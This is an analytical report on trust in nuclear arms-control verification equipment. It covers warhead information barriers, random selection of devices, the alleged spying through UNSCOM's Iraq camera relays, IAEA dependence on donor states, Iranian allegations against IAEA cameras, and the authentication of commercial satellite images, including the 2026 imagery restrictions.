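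Kütt and Glaser chose the 6502, a processor from the 1970s that powered early home computers, for their warhead inspection system. It has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor, and hobbyists have photographed its circuits and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. Kütt and Glaser argue that its makers are very unlikely to have hidden a flaw in it to defeat an inspection system that nobody had yet designed. Earlier information barriers were harder to check, and one American system ran Windows XP.

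Their prototype is an Apple IIe computer with two new circuit cards, connected to a standard gamma-ray detector. It sorts the gamma rays into 12 energy ranges, or bins, and compares the counts with a template using

χ² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² / *Tᵢ*,

where *Mᵢ* is the count in bin *i* for the item and *Tᵢ* is the count in the template. If the template has 10,000 counts in a bin and the item gives 10,300, that bin adds 300² / 10,000 = 9 to the total. Chance variation alone adds about 1 per bin on average, so a total far above 12 suggests a different item. Kütt and Glaser arbitrarily set the limit for a pass at 100, which treaty partners would have to negotiate.

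Researchers testing a prototype measured a cobalt source 150 times, then added a little radioactive caesium and measured the two together another 150 times. The test clearly separated the two sets of measurements. At the radiation levels expected in an inspection, each measurement would take two to three minutes. But the experiment used weak laboratory sources, so it does not show how well the prototype would distinguish a warhead from a good imitation.

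The processor's age gives no assurance about the two new cards, which supply the detector's high voltage and digitise its signals. The 6502 also has to be genuine. Factories still make it, and someone could put a different circuit in an identical package. Kütt and Glaser proposed checking the chip with X-ray microscopy or confirming its age, but left this to future work.

### Choosing among identical devices

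Random selection allows the host to keep the last private access while giving the inspectors some protection against tampering. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, describe the idea, and the 2012 Los Alamos paper builds it into a full procedure:

1. The two sides agree on a design, and the host certifies several identical devices.
2. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and one or more others to take home.
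3. In their own laboratory, they take those others apart and compare them with the agreed design.
4. Both sides seal the remaining devices and keep them as spares.
5. They test the chosen device together and use it to measure the warhead.

Kouzes and Fuller call random selection perhaps the most powerful authentication tool. It forces the host to decide which devices to alter before it knows which ones the inspectors will use or examine.

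Suppose the host delivers *N* devices, of which it has altered *k*, and the inspectors examine *n*. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The inspectors could pick C(*N*, *n*) different sets of devices to examine, and C(*N* − *k*, *n*) of those sets contain no altered device. The probability of finding at least one altered device is therefore

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

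There are 252 ways to choose five of ten devices for examination. If the host has altered one device, 126 of those sets exclude it, so *P*, the probability of examining at least one altered device, is 0.50. If the host has altered two, only 56 sets exclude both, and *P* rises to 0.78.

An altered device is useful to a cheating host only if the inspectors choose it for the measurement. If the host alters one device in ten, the device has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection but only a 10 per cent chance of being chosen. In the other 40 per cent of cases, it ends up undetected among the spares, where the inspectors might pick it as a replacement later. Altering a second device lowers the host's chance of success to about 9 per cent (2/10 × 4/9), because the inspectors would have to choose one altered device for the measurement and leave the other unexamined.

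The formula is correct only if examiners always recognise an altered device. If they recognise one only 60 per cent of the time, the chance of catching a single altered device falls from 0.50 to 0.30. The chosen device must also stay unchanged until the measurement, so the inspectors need seals or tamper-indicating enclosures from the moment they pick it. MacArthur and colleagues warn that this is particularly hard for a large machine deep inside the host's country. They recommend building instruments from modules, so that inspectors can take home one part instead of an entire neutron counter. The modules should not be too small, though, because small items are harder to keep track of.

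"Altered" in the formula means different from the agreed design. If the flaw is in the design itself, every device matches the drawings, so *k* is zero, and *P* is also zero however many devices the inspectors take apart. For example, the agreed software might misidentify a certain mixture of radioactive sources as plutonium. All ten devices would then contain the error and still pass the comparison. An engineer studying one of them might notice the error, but examining four more identical devices would not improve the chances.

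Other tests that rely on comparison have the same limit. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) proposes using fuzz testing to look for tampering, which means feeding a system many unusual inputs and watching for unexpected responses. If the inspectors judge those responses against a trusted copy, an error in both copies will not show up as a difference.

A simpler design has fewer places where such an error could go unnoticed. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier built from separate analog components, for use in a test that passes a neutron beam through the item. The barrier counts only the neutrons in a few chosen energy ranges, whereas earlier versions of the test recorded the full spectrum. It is still a proof of concept, and two rival states would have to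 agree on which energy ranges to count, since a poor choice could let a dummy warhead pass on every correctly built copy.

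## Equipment from a third state with its own aims

Two nuclear rivals examining a warhead detector each expect the other to tamper with it. An inspectorate that accepts equipment from a friendly government may be less suspicious, and the host may not get to examine the equipment at all. The best-known case is UNSCOM, the Special Commission that the UN Security Council set up after the 1991 Gulf War to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM relied heavily on experts and hardware lent by governments.

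### UNSCOM's cameras

In April 1993 UNSCOM asked the US State Department for equipment to watch two rocket-motor test stands, each about 75 km from Baghdad. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory delivered two video systems within two weeks, according to *The development of a monitoring system for use in Iraq* (1996). A second design went into service in June 1994 and extended the monitoring to 25 sites. International negotiations alone set the timetable, and the engineers had no time to consider a wide range of suppliers from other countries.

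UNSCOM's cameras sent pictures by radio to its monitoring centre in Baghdad almost as soon as they were taken, according to *Lessons from UNSCOM and IAEA regarding remote monitoring and air sampling* (1996). *Remote Monitoring of Dual-Capable Biological Facilities in Iraq* (2016) reports more than a hundred cameras. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) reports 30, at seven sites, but that count covers only suspected chemical and biological weapons plants.

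The system's tamper sensors could help UNSCOM catch an Iraqi who opened a camera, but they offered little protection against the technicians UNSCOM had sent to install and repair the equipment.

### The report of March 1999

On 2 March 1999 The Washington Post, citing unnamed American officials, reported that United States intelligence had secretly rigged this equipment. According to Springer's summary of the report in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, American technicians installed new equipment in 1996 to relay the cameras' pictures to Baghdad, and hid antennas in it that intercepted microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units.

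CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* adds details from the Post. The technicians were intelligence operatives, and at least two others the United States lent to run the cameras worked for the CIA. The spying lasted three years. UNSCOM did not know about it, had not authorised it and gained nothing from it.

The White House and the State Department refused to comment directly on the report. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but said everything it did was meant to support UNSCOM. He would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been kept uninformed. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, UNSCOM's head Richard Butler and his predecessor Rolf Ekeus all denied knowing of such an operation. "Did someone piggyback on us for their own purposes? I don't know", Butler said the next day, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-UK Air Attacks Against Iraq Continue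 as UN Reviews Policy* (1999).

These denials are consistent with the Post's report, which said UNSCOM knew nothing, but all three men would have said the same if there had been no antennas. The public evidence therefore consists mainly of anonymous officials' statements to one newspaper and a government's refusal to deny them.

### The operation UNSCOM knew about

Two months earlier, newspapers had revealed a different eavesdropping operation, which UNSCOM knew about. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reports that it began in February 1996. Inspectors in UNSCOM's Baghdad headquarters used American scanners to listen to the radios and mobile phones of the Iraqi units that hid weapons from them. British and Israeli analysts helped interpret what they heard.

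The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed interception equipment at UNSCOM's request, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Those involved disagreed about who controlled the operation. Ekeus said that UN inspectors had run it. Scott Ritter, an American who had led the UNSCOM team investigating Iraq's concealment, said that this was true in the early years but that the United States took over in April 1998 with Butler's approval. He said that the Americans had not once briefed UNSCOM on the results by the time he resigned that August. Butler called the claim that he had handed over control "completely false". Arms Control Today cites a report that Butler and his American deputy received the intercepts relevant to disarmament, while the United States kept the rest.

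UNSCOM had asked for the listening equipment used in this operation and knew its purpose. The Post reported that other listening equipment was hidden inside a camera system and collected military communications unrelated to UNSCOM's mandate. If the Post was right, better rules on sharing intercepts would not have helped, because UNSCOM did not know the intercepts existed.

### Authentic pictures from a rigged relay

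Signing the pictures would not have exposed the antennas, because the antennas did not alter them. Inspectors who visited the sites could also have confirmed that the pictures were accurate.

Equipment authentication should, in principle, reveal an added antenna, but only if the examiner knows what belongs in the device. A radio relay needs antennas, cables and a power supply, so one more receiver might look like a backup. If the supplier also wrote the drawings, it could include the hidden part under a harmless name. The pictures were also correct and kept arriving, so UNSCOM had less reason to suspect the relay.

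### What might have revealed the antennas

Full disclosure of the design would have been a good start. The supplier would list every antenna and receiver, with its purpose and the frequencies it could receive, and engineers from another country would compare the list with the equipment. A camera relay does not require a receiver tuned to Iraqi military frequencies. The comparison would be harder today because software can retune many radios after an inspection.

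Measuring emissions might also have helped, though an antenna that only receives emits very little. The intercepted conversations had to leave the site, and if the relay transmitted them, it would have sent more data than the pictures required. For example, a relay that sends one 40-kilobyte picture a minute averages about 5,300 bits per second. Adding one radio conversation, compressed to 2,400 bits per second, would increase the traffic by about 45 per cent, which an inspectorate could notice if it measured the traffic.

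A careful supplier could hide the extra traffic in the padding, because encrypted speech looks just like random data. An inspectorate therefore needs to control both the padding and the encryption. Measuring the traffic would also miss a device that recorded conversations on a tape for a technician to collect.

Teams of mixed nationality could have made the operation harder to conceal, because a technician from another country might have noticed the antennas or objected to them. Ritter's account of the operation that UNSCOM knew about suggests that this depends on who chooses the team. In *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen, 1999), he says that after the Americans took over, they wanted foreigners to operate the equipment but accepted only those with US security clearances. An Australian who joined in July 1998 soon told Ritter he was worried, because he was handling a very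 high volume of data, received no feedback on it, and thought the operation was not what UNSCOM was supposed to be doing. If Ritter's account is accurate, even an operator the Americans had cleared raised the alarm, but he had no independent body to report to. A better team would include someone whose government would gain by exposing the supplier.

Iraq had the strongest reason to look for hidden antennas. But it was also hiding weapons programmes from the inspectors, who could hardly let it take the monitoring equipment apart at will. Random selection, which MacArthur and colleagues proposed for warhead detectors, could have limited the risk of letting Iraq examine the equipment. Iraq would have picked a few relays to examine with UNSCOM present, and UNSCOM would then have replaced them.

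A supplier that wants to listen to particular headquarters needs to rig only the relays nearby, so the number of relays examined would matter. Suppose it has rigged three of 25. If the host examines two at random, the chance of finding at least one rigged relay is 1 − C(22, 2)/C(25, 2), or 23 per cent. Examining five raises the chance to about 50 per cent. UNSCOM could also have assigned the relays to sites at random, so that the supplier could not place the rigged ones near its targets. That would fail if the same technicians could add antennas later during repairs, so someone else would need to watch the repairs.

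### The Amorim panel

In January 1999, before the Post's report on the cameras, the Security Council had set up a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim to advise on resuming monitoring in Iraq. Of its 20 members, 14 came from UNSCOM or the IAEA. The Council had not asked it to investigate spying, but several of its recommendations address the problem. Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, sent them to the Council:

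- The UN should set specifications for all monitoring equipment, including power units, and arrange for suitably qualified people to maintain it.
- It should select and buy new monitoring technology independently.
- It should employ more of its own staff and make less use of people whom governments lend free of charge.
- Intelligence should flow only towards the inspectorate, apart from any dialogue needed to clarify it.
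- Nobody should use the monitoring system for purposes other than those in the Council's resolutions.

The panel also wanted a long-term, independent source of funding. Without one, an inspectorate that is free to buy its own equipment may still have to accept whatever a government offers.

The rule on intelligence would have applied most directly to the operation UNSCOM had requested. An agency secretly using the cameras would already have been breaking the rules, so forbidding it again would have made little difference. Independent purchasing and maintenance would have made the antennas much harder to install. But the paragraph on equipment does not mention testing for hidden functions, so a rigged device from a commercial supplier might still have gone undetected.

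The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, when the Post published its report. But the report gave UNSCOM's critics another argument against letting the inspectors return. Butler pleaded with governments not to discard the whole system "for one flaw", but the Council later replaced UNSCOM with a new commission. In August 2000 the CIA reported that Iraq had dismantled the cameras. It added that the loss of access made it difficult for both the United States and the UN to assess Iraq's weapons programmes.

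### Who equips the IAEA

Many more governments help the IAEA than took part in Livermore's hurried work for UNSCOM. The first Member State Support Programme began in 1977, and 24 are now active, according to the IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes*. The European Commission runs one, and the others belong to Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran has no programme.

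The IAEA decides what it needs before it asks for help. For the list of priorities it published in January 2026, it consulted every division of its safeguards department. Managers ranked the proposals by their effect on verification, expected efficiency gains, return on effort, the risk of going without, and urgency. A separate programme, updated every two years, turns these priorities into specific tasks for contributors.

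The priorities describe a result and let contributors propose how to achieve it. This encourages new ideas, but it would also suit a supplier that wanted to add something of its own. Haddal and colleagues' advice to specify what a device must not be able to do is therefore especially useful. The ranking criteria also do not cover who would build the device, so the IAEA has to address that later, when it tests and authorises the equipment.

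At that stage, a different country's programme reviews the device for vulnerabilities. This review would have a reasonable chance of finding an antenna in the original design, but it could not find one that a technician added years later at the plant. Contributors also provide plants for field tests, so the IAEA may test an instrument at a plant provided by the state that designed it.

Governments also lend staff to the IAEA. The agency's website presents placing "cost-free experts" in its secretariat as a way for a state to develop its own expertise. The Amorim panel had recommended limiting such loans, and the technicians in the Post's report were also on loan. This does not show that any of the IAEA's experts has misused the position, but an expert who expects to return to a government job has divided loyalties. The agency can reduce the risk by not letting one country's experts design,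 approve and maintain the same equipment.

The IAEA's regular budget covers core work such as inspections, but the agency acknowledges that developing new capabilities "depends heavily" on voluntary contributions. Contributors make no annual commitment, so a government can withdraw its support at short notice. The support programmes also recently helped maintain and improve 16 of the agency's specialised software applications, so the IAEA may need a contributor's help long after it has accepted a product. The agency also lists the ability to detect break-ins to unattended equipment among the things for which it needs outside help.

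It is harder to establish whether the IAEA depends on only a few states or companies. Its 2026 document lists the contributing governments, but not how much equipment or money each provides or which companies make the equipment. American laboratories have been important in individual cases, such as the metal seal and the neutron counters for J-MOX. But these laboratories also publish a lot about their work, which may make their share look larger than it is. A useful inventory would list who designed, built and maintains each type of device, and how long the IAEA could manage without those suppliers.

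The IAEA wants to make the support it receives more predictable by asking governments to commit to particular areas, such as training or laboratories. It also wants to attract new contributors and is exploring a fund that could accept money, services and equipment from private companies. More contributors would reduce the damage if one withdrew. But if a single government committed to one kind of equipment, the IAEA could become more dependent on that government for it, even with more contributors overall.

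### Iranian allegations

Iran has repeatedly accused its enemies of spying on it through the IAEA. The accusation most relevant to equipment followed an apparent sabotage attack on 23 June 2021 at Karaj, a workshop that makes parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran blamed Israel and removed the IAEA's four cameras there. *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022) reports that Iran suggested a foreign power might have hacked the cameras to carry out the attack, and that it cited its investigation as a reason to keep inspectors out.

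Iran offered no evidence for its claim, according to TribLive. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, called the idea "absurd" and said that nobody could tamper with the cameras, but no vulnerability assessment could justify so absolute an assurance. When Iran let the IAEA examine the removed cameras in September, one was missing its data storage unit. Iran said that the sabotage had destroyed the recordings. Iran had held the cameras for more than two months by then, so examining them could no longer reliably show their condition before the attack.

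Iran and the IAEA settled the dispute by agreeing that Iran could examine a sample camera. Under the agreement of 15 December, described in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), the agency would give Iran's security and judicial officials the camera and technical information about it. They would analyse the camera four days later with inspectors present. An Iranian official said Iran could not open the cameras without the IAEA's agreement, according to IRNA (2021), Iran's state news agency. The IAEA reportedly installed the replacements on schedule before the end of the month.

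This procedure let Iran look for a transmitter without being alone with a camera that the IAEA would later rely on. However, inspecting the sample could show only whether the standard design contained a transmitter. It would reveal little about the replacement cameras unless Iran had picked the sample at random from the same batch. It also could not reveal whether someone had altered one of the original cameras.

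The allegations broadened after the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025. That month, the vice speaker of Iran's parliament said that Iran would no longer allow IAEA cameras at its nuclear sites, according to Eghtesad Online's *Iran bars Grossi, IAEA cameras from nuclear sites* (2025). He said that Iran had found sensitive data about the sites in documents obtained from Israel. In July, a senior lawmaker claimed that inspectors had hidden microchips in their shoes, according to Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025). Independent engineers could test that claim if Iran gave them one of the chips and a record of who had handled it since its discovery.

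By then, an Iranian law had suspended cooperation until the country's Supreme National Security Council was satisfied that certain conditions had been met. According to the IAEA (2025), Grossi wrote to Iran's foreign minister on 12 July that restoring normal collaboration was important and that agreeing on how to do so was urgent.

In November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). A week later, Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reported that Iran would not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites.

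Examining another camera could not settle Eslami's accusation, because a camera with no hidden functions sends its pictures to Vienna as agreed, and any leak would happen after they arrived. To investigate a leak, the IAEA would need records of who had opened each file, and someone trusted by both the IAEA and Iran would have to check them. Finding a site's details in Israeli documents would not identify the source either, because Israel could have obtained them from its own agents, from satellites or from someone inside Iran.

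## Buying satellite images on the market

Satellites can photograph Iran's nuclear sites without its consent, and Iran can't remove them as it could the IAEA's cameras, which were in Iranian buildings. The IAEA owns no satellites. It once relied on governments for detailed satellite images and saw only what they chose to share. It now buys the images from companies, which operate under the laws of their home countries.

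### Pictures that governments chose

In February 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors studied American reconnaissance photographs of Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site. The photographs appeared to show that North Korea had disguised two places where it might have kept waste from separating plutonium. The United States had chosen the pictures, their dates and their level of detail, and the IAEA could not order another one to test the interpretation. The agency's own inspectors had, however, taken samples suggesting that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused to open the two places and objected that the agency was using a hostile state's intelligence.

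Civilian satellites could not yet provide a substitute. In pictures from the French satellite SPOT-1, launched in February 1986, each pixel covered a square of ground 10 m across. A lorry 10 m long and 2.5 m wide would fill a quarter of one pixel and blend into the road. Lafitte, Johnson and colleagues (2021), all IAEA staff, write in *Space-Borne Remote Sensing Data Capabilities to Support Safeguards Needs* that such pictures could reveal the construction of a large nuclear complex or an unusual amount of rail or ship traffic. They consider Ikonos, an American satellite launched in September 1999, the first commercial satellite suitable for safeguards. It was also the first to deliver images with pixels smaller than a metre.

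A lorry that covers 25 pixels at a resolution of 1 m covers nearly 280 at 30 cm, which the better commercial satellites now achieve. With pixels smaller than half a metre, analysts can measure the height of a building and tell different types of container apart. Lafitte and colleagues expect resolution to stop improving at about 15 cm, because water in the atmosphere blurs anything finer.

### An imagery unit in Vienna

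In May 1997 the Board approved the model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that widens the inspectors' rights. Andersson (2000) writes in *IAEA Safeguards* that it gave the agency the legal basis for using open sources to look for undeclared nuclear activities. His study, which Sweden's nuclear regulator commissioned, sets out a plan for a small imagery unit within the safeguards department. Four specialists would handle about three cases a week and several hundred images a year. The unit would cost roughly $1.5 million a year, or about $10,000 a case.

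Andersson worked for SSC Satellitbild, a Swedish satellite-image company. Under his plan, the IAEA would have left the ordering and initial processing of images to a few outside suppliers, which would have suited such a company. The plan also made practical sense, because four people could hardly negotiate with every satellite operator and still have time to interpret the pictures. But it would have put another company between the satellite and the analyst, and that company could have altered the image.

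The IAEA set up its own imagery analysis unit and now buys more images than the blueprint planned. It acquired at least 2,800 in 2025, or nearly eight a day. The agency does not appear to publish what it pays for them. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in an American journalism review, reports that the European company Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for an image. At that price, 2,800 images would cost between about half a million and a million dollars. The real figure could be quite different, because companies usually charge more for a new image than for an archived one, and they sell some data by subscription.

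There also appears to be no public list of how much the agency buys from each vendor, but the picture credits in Lafitte and colleagues' paper show some of its sources. They include Maxar of the United States (now called Vantor), Airbus, e-GEOS of Italy, ICEYE of Finland and a South Korean supplier, as well as public American and European satellites. The agency's analysts are therefore familiar with images from suppliers under several governments, even if most of its purchases come from one or two.

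### From an order to a finding

An analyst begins with a question about a place, which may have come up in a state's declaration, an inspector's notes, a newspaper or another government's tip. The analyst then looks for existing pictures. The IAEA reported in 2025 that its staff can now choose these directly from a provider's online catalogue. Archived pictures are especially useful for verification because the satellite took them before anyone knew inspectors would ask for them. If the archive has nothing suitable, the agency orders a new picture, and the company points a satellite at the site the next time one passes over, though clouds may hide the site.

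Andersson works through an invented case in a country called Alphaland. Analysts compare a coarse American Landsat image from May 1998 with a SPOT image from January 1999. Between the two images, a runway has grown from about 800 to 1,200 m, and building complexes larger than any others in the region have appeared beside a river that could supply cooling water. The Landsat image included a heat measurement, which showed no warm water flowing into the river. The SPOT satellite had no heat sensor, so the later image could not show whether this had changed.

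The analysts conclude that Alphaland may well be building a nuclear site, but they cannot tell what kind. The IAEA therefore asks Alphaland for an explanation. At the same time, it orders sharper pictures so that it does not have to rely on Alphaland's answer. It uses two operators because the area is often cloudy and one of them might fail.

Other sensors can narrow down the possibilities. Suppose a state declares that it has shut down a uranium plant. Ordinary pictures may show how many cars are in the car park. Radar satellites, which send out their own signal, also work at night and through cloud. Analysts can compare two radar images taken from almost the same position to find out whether someone has moved cylinders in the storage yard. A heat sensor may show that the plant is still warm, although Lafitte and colleagues caution that commercial heat images have been too coarse for anything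 but large facilities. Each sign has an innocent explanation, since maintenance crews also drive to work and heat the building. The case for requesting an inspection is stronger when several signs suggest that the plant is still running.

Analysts routinely use the images to draw a plan of each nuclear site and check whether the state has declared every building. *Completing the picture* (Quevenco, 2016) describes how the IAEA also uses images to prepare for inspections and to look for changes at sites between visits. The agency has no inspectors in North Korea, so it uses images to follow work at Yongbyon and keep an up-to-date plan for a possible return.

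Satellite images are much less useful for monitoring activity underground. Repeated radar measurements can detect the ground sinking by a centimetre or less, which may reveal digging, but they cannot show what is in a tunnel. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and diplomats believe it is inside the tunnel network there, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). An inspector would have to enter the tunnels to check for centrifuges, because a satellite can photograph only what is outside, such as lorries at the entrance.

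### Authenticating an image

Andersson describes how someone could mislead the agency by changing an image's pixels to remove an object, moving an object to the wrong position, or giving the image a false date. The vendor could do any of these, and so could someone who intercepted the file on its way to Vienna.

Tampering in transit is easier to guard against than tampering by the satellite operator. The agency can take delivery directly from the operator instead of through a reseller, and the operator can digitally sign the file. But the operator could alter an image before signing it, and the signature would still be valid, so analysts also have to examine the image itself.

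They can start with the metadata, the record of when and from where the satellite took the picture. Independent observers track satellites and publish their orbits, so an analyst can calculate whether this one could have seen the site at that minute and from that angle. The shadows should also match the date. An object of height *h* casts a shadow of length

*L* = *h* / tan *e*,

where *e* is the sun's angle above the horizon. At Isfahan the noon sun reaches about 57° in late March and 34° in late December. A chimney 60 m tall therefore casts a noon shadow of just under 40 m in March and almost 90 m in December. If a company sold a December picture as one from March, an analyst who knew the chimney's height would notice.

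This check is good at catching clumsy forgeries, but near the March equinox it could easily miss a date that is wrong by one day, because the shadow changes by only about 60 cm a day, or two pixels in a sharp image. A picture from the same day a year earlier would also have the right shadows, so analysts can look for things that change from year to year, such as a half-finished building.

The IAEA can also check images against what its inspectors have seen on the ground. Inspectors know where the fences, roads and storage tanks are at sites they have visited, and may have measured some of them. If a familiar building is missing from an image or appears 20 m out of place, the analyst has reason to suspect an error or a forgery. The agency has little to compare an image with if no inspector has visited the site, such as a suspected secret plant.

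Buying a second picture from another company is a better test, and Andersson thought it could expose all the kinds of manipulation he had listed. The test is stronger if the second picture comes from a different type of sensor, because someone who erased a building from an optical image would also need to erase it from another company's radar data. When checking for vehicles, the two satellites must pass over at about the same time, since a lorry could drive away between pictures. A gap of several days is usually acceptable for buildings.

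Andersson proposed making these checks on a sample of the images to limit the cost. Sampling is more likely to catch a supplier that alters many images than one that alters few. If the IAEA bought a second picture for 5 per cent of its images, it would have about a 64 per cent chance of double-checking at least one of 20 altered images (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the supplier had altered only one, the chance would be 5 per cent, and a supplier with a single site to hide might not need to alter more. The agency would therefore do better to check every image that an important conclusion depends on, and sample the rest.

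The blueprint also proposed unannounced visits to the supplier, during which IAEA staff would watch it reprocess the raw satellite data and compare the result with the image delivered. This would expose changes made during processing but not false raw data. A company that works for its country's military might also refuse such visits.

### When a government offers a picture

Governments still show the IAEA their own pictures and suggest places to look. The agency can now treat such a picture as a tip, buy its own images of the same place, and search commercial archives for earlier ones. If the site looks the same in the commercial images, the agency no longer has to rely on the government's picture. If no commercial satellite passed over at the right time, the agency can ask the government for the original file and then look for other evidence, such as environmental samples.

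In 2026, reporters at The Washington Post checked satellite images released by Iran. The images showed what Iran described as more than a hundred successful strikes on facilities used by the United States and its partners, and they needed checking because Iran had reason to exaggerate the damage. According to CJR, the reporters laid them over the latest sharp images they could get from the American company Planet Labs, and over coarser ones from Copernicus, the European Union's public satellite programme. The comparisons suggested that Iran's images were genuine. The reporters also searched older Planet images and found ten damaged or destroyed structures that were missing from the Iranian ones.

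A government can also mislead with genuine pictures by releasing only those that support its case, or it may misread them honestly. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the UN Security Council satellite pictures that he said revealed Iraq clearing a munitions depot before an inspection. Hans Blix, who led the commission that had replaced UNSCOM, did not question the pictures' authenticity, but replied that they were taken several weeks apart and that the movement could just as easily have been routine. Daily pictures from those weeks might have shown whether the lorries came regularly, and commercial satellites can now often supply such a series.

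### What the vendor still controls

Buying images lets the IAEA choose its own targets, including sites that no government has mentioned, and look at them again every week. The agency's own staff interpret the images and can show them to the state concerned. A government that lends images from a spy satellite may forbid the agency to show them, because they reveal what the satellite can do. A state accused on the basis of a commercial image can buy the same image and dispute what it shows.

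However, the agency's rights depend on its licence from the vendor, which may limit who can see or publish an image. The vendor also sets the price and decides whose order comes first. A satellite can take only a limited number of pictures as it passes over a region, and in a crisis many customers want the same ones. The US government is the American vendors' largest customer, so its requests carry considerable weight, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

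Donations depend on the company's or its government's goodwill. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the IAEA received 157 commercial images of Japan in less than three months. Quevenco reports that 130 of them were free, through a scheme for crises. No government had a reason to withhold those pictures, so this case is weak evidence of what would happen in a war.

Governments can also limit the detail of the images a company sells. A 1996 American law forbids licensing images of Israel that are sharper than those available from other commercial sources. Until 2020, the US government interpreted this as a resolution limit of 2 m, although American satellites could photograph the rest of the region in much finer detail.

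The vendor can also learn from an order what the inspectorate is interested in. If the IAEA asked for a picture of an empty valley, the vendor's government might learn of the IAEA's suspicion, and so might the state that owned the valley. Andersson wanted only a few vetted employees at each supplier to know that the IAEA was the customer. Companies that photograph most of the world every day reduce this risk, because the IAEA can use pictures they would have taken anyway. But a company's records may still show which pictures the IAEA opened.

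### Orders, purchases and requests

American licensing law gives the government shutter control, the power to restrict what satellite companies collect or sell. Since 1992 every commercial satellite operator based in the United States has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The licence lets the government order a company to withhold images on national security grounds. According to CJR, the government has never formally used this power. In 2020 the government changed the rules to narrow the power and promised to apply any restriction to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

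The US government has also restricted access to satellite images by buying them. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. Other customers then could not order new pictures, although no official had prohibited it. This would be much more expensive today, now that several companies operate hundreds of satellites.

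Companies may also restrict images under their own policies or at a government's informal request. Planet and Maxar limited or delayed images of Gaza after the war there began in October 2023. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory. In 2025 Washington temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images that the US government had bought for it, which shows a further weakness of receiving images through another government's contract.

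Customers may find an informal request harder to challenge than an order. A formal order would have to be limited to the smallest area and shortest period, and a company could point out that it was not. A voluntary restriction is the company's own decision, so it can last as long as the company and the government like. The 2026 restrictions on images of Iran were voluntary.

### The images withheld in 2026

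The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Planet Labs, which has more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the Earth's land every day, normally releases its sharpest pictures within hours. On 6 March it announced a four-day delay for new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones. A few days later it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran, as Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) reports. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* says Planet notified customers on 9 March.

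On 4 April the delay became indefinite. Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images of the conflict region, and that Planet would withhold all of its images of the region from 9 March onward. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reports that the company expected this to last until the war ended. Planet would still release individual images for urgent, mission-critical needs or in the public interest.

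Planet's competitor Vantor said the government had not contacted it. It was already restricting images of parts of the Middle East under a longstanding policy that could limit both new orders and purchases from its archive. In early March, Vantor had published images of the region, mostly of damage to Iranian sites, and said its satellites had detected rebuilding at several nuclear and missile facilities. Those releases soon stopped. Anyone who relied on them saw only images that someone else had selected, as the IAEA's Board had in 1993.

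Planet began restoring access to its Middle East imagery in early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). The United States resumed its attacks on Iran on 7 July. Militarnyi reports that access was still only partly restored by November.

Some reports that month suggested new restrictions. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) describes new pressure on the companies and restrictions that had spread to Gaza and Lebanon. Both this article and Militarnyi's summarise an opinion piece by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, which The New York Times published on 11 November. According to Militarnyi, the piece is about limits that had been in place for much of the year. It does not clearly establish that the government made another request in November. One new development was that the House Intelligence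 Committee had asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that work for the government.

### What the restrictions may have cost the IAEA

Neither the IAEA nor Planet appears to have said publicly whether the restrictions applied to the agency's orders. Planet's exception for urgent needs could well have covered them, but the company would have decided which requests qualified. The agency could also have bought from other vendors. Abdel-Ghani lists monitoring Iran's nuclear programme among the work the restrictions put at risk, but gives no example of an image the IAEA failed to get.

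If the restrictions did apply, they came at a bad time for the agency. Its inspectors were shut out of the bombed sites, so it relied on satellite images for much of what it could still see there, including the traffic at the Isfahan tunnels that it had cited when asking for access.

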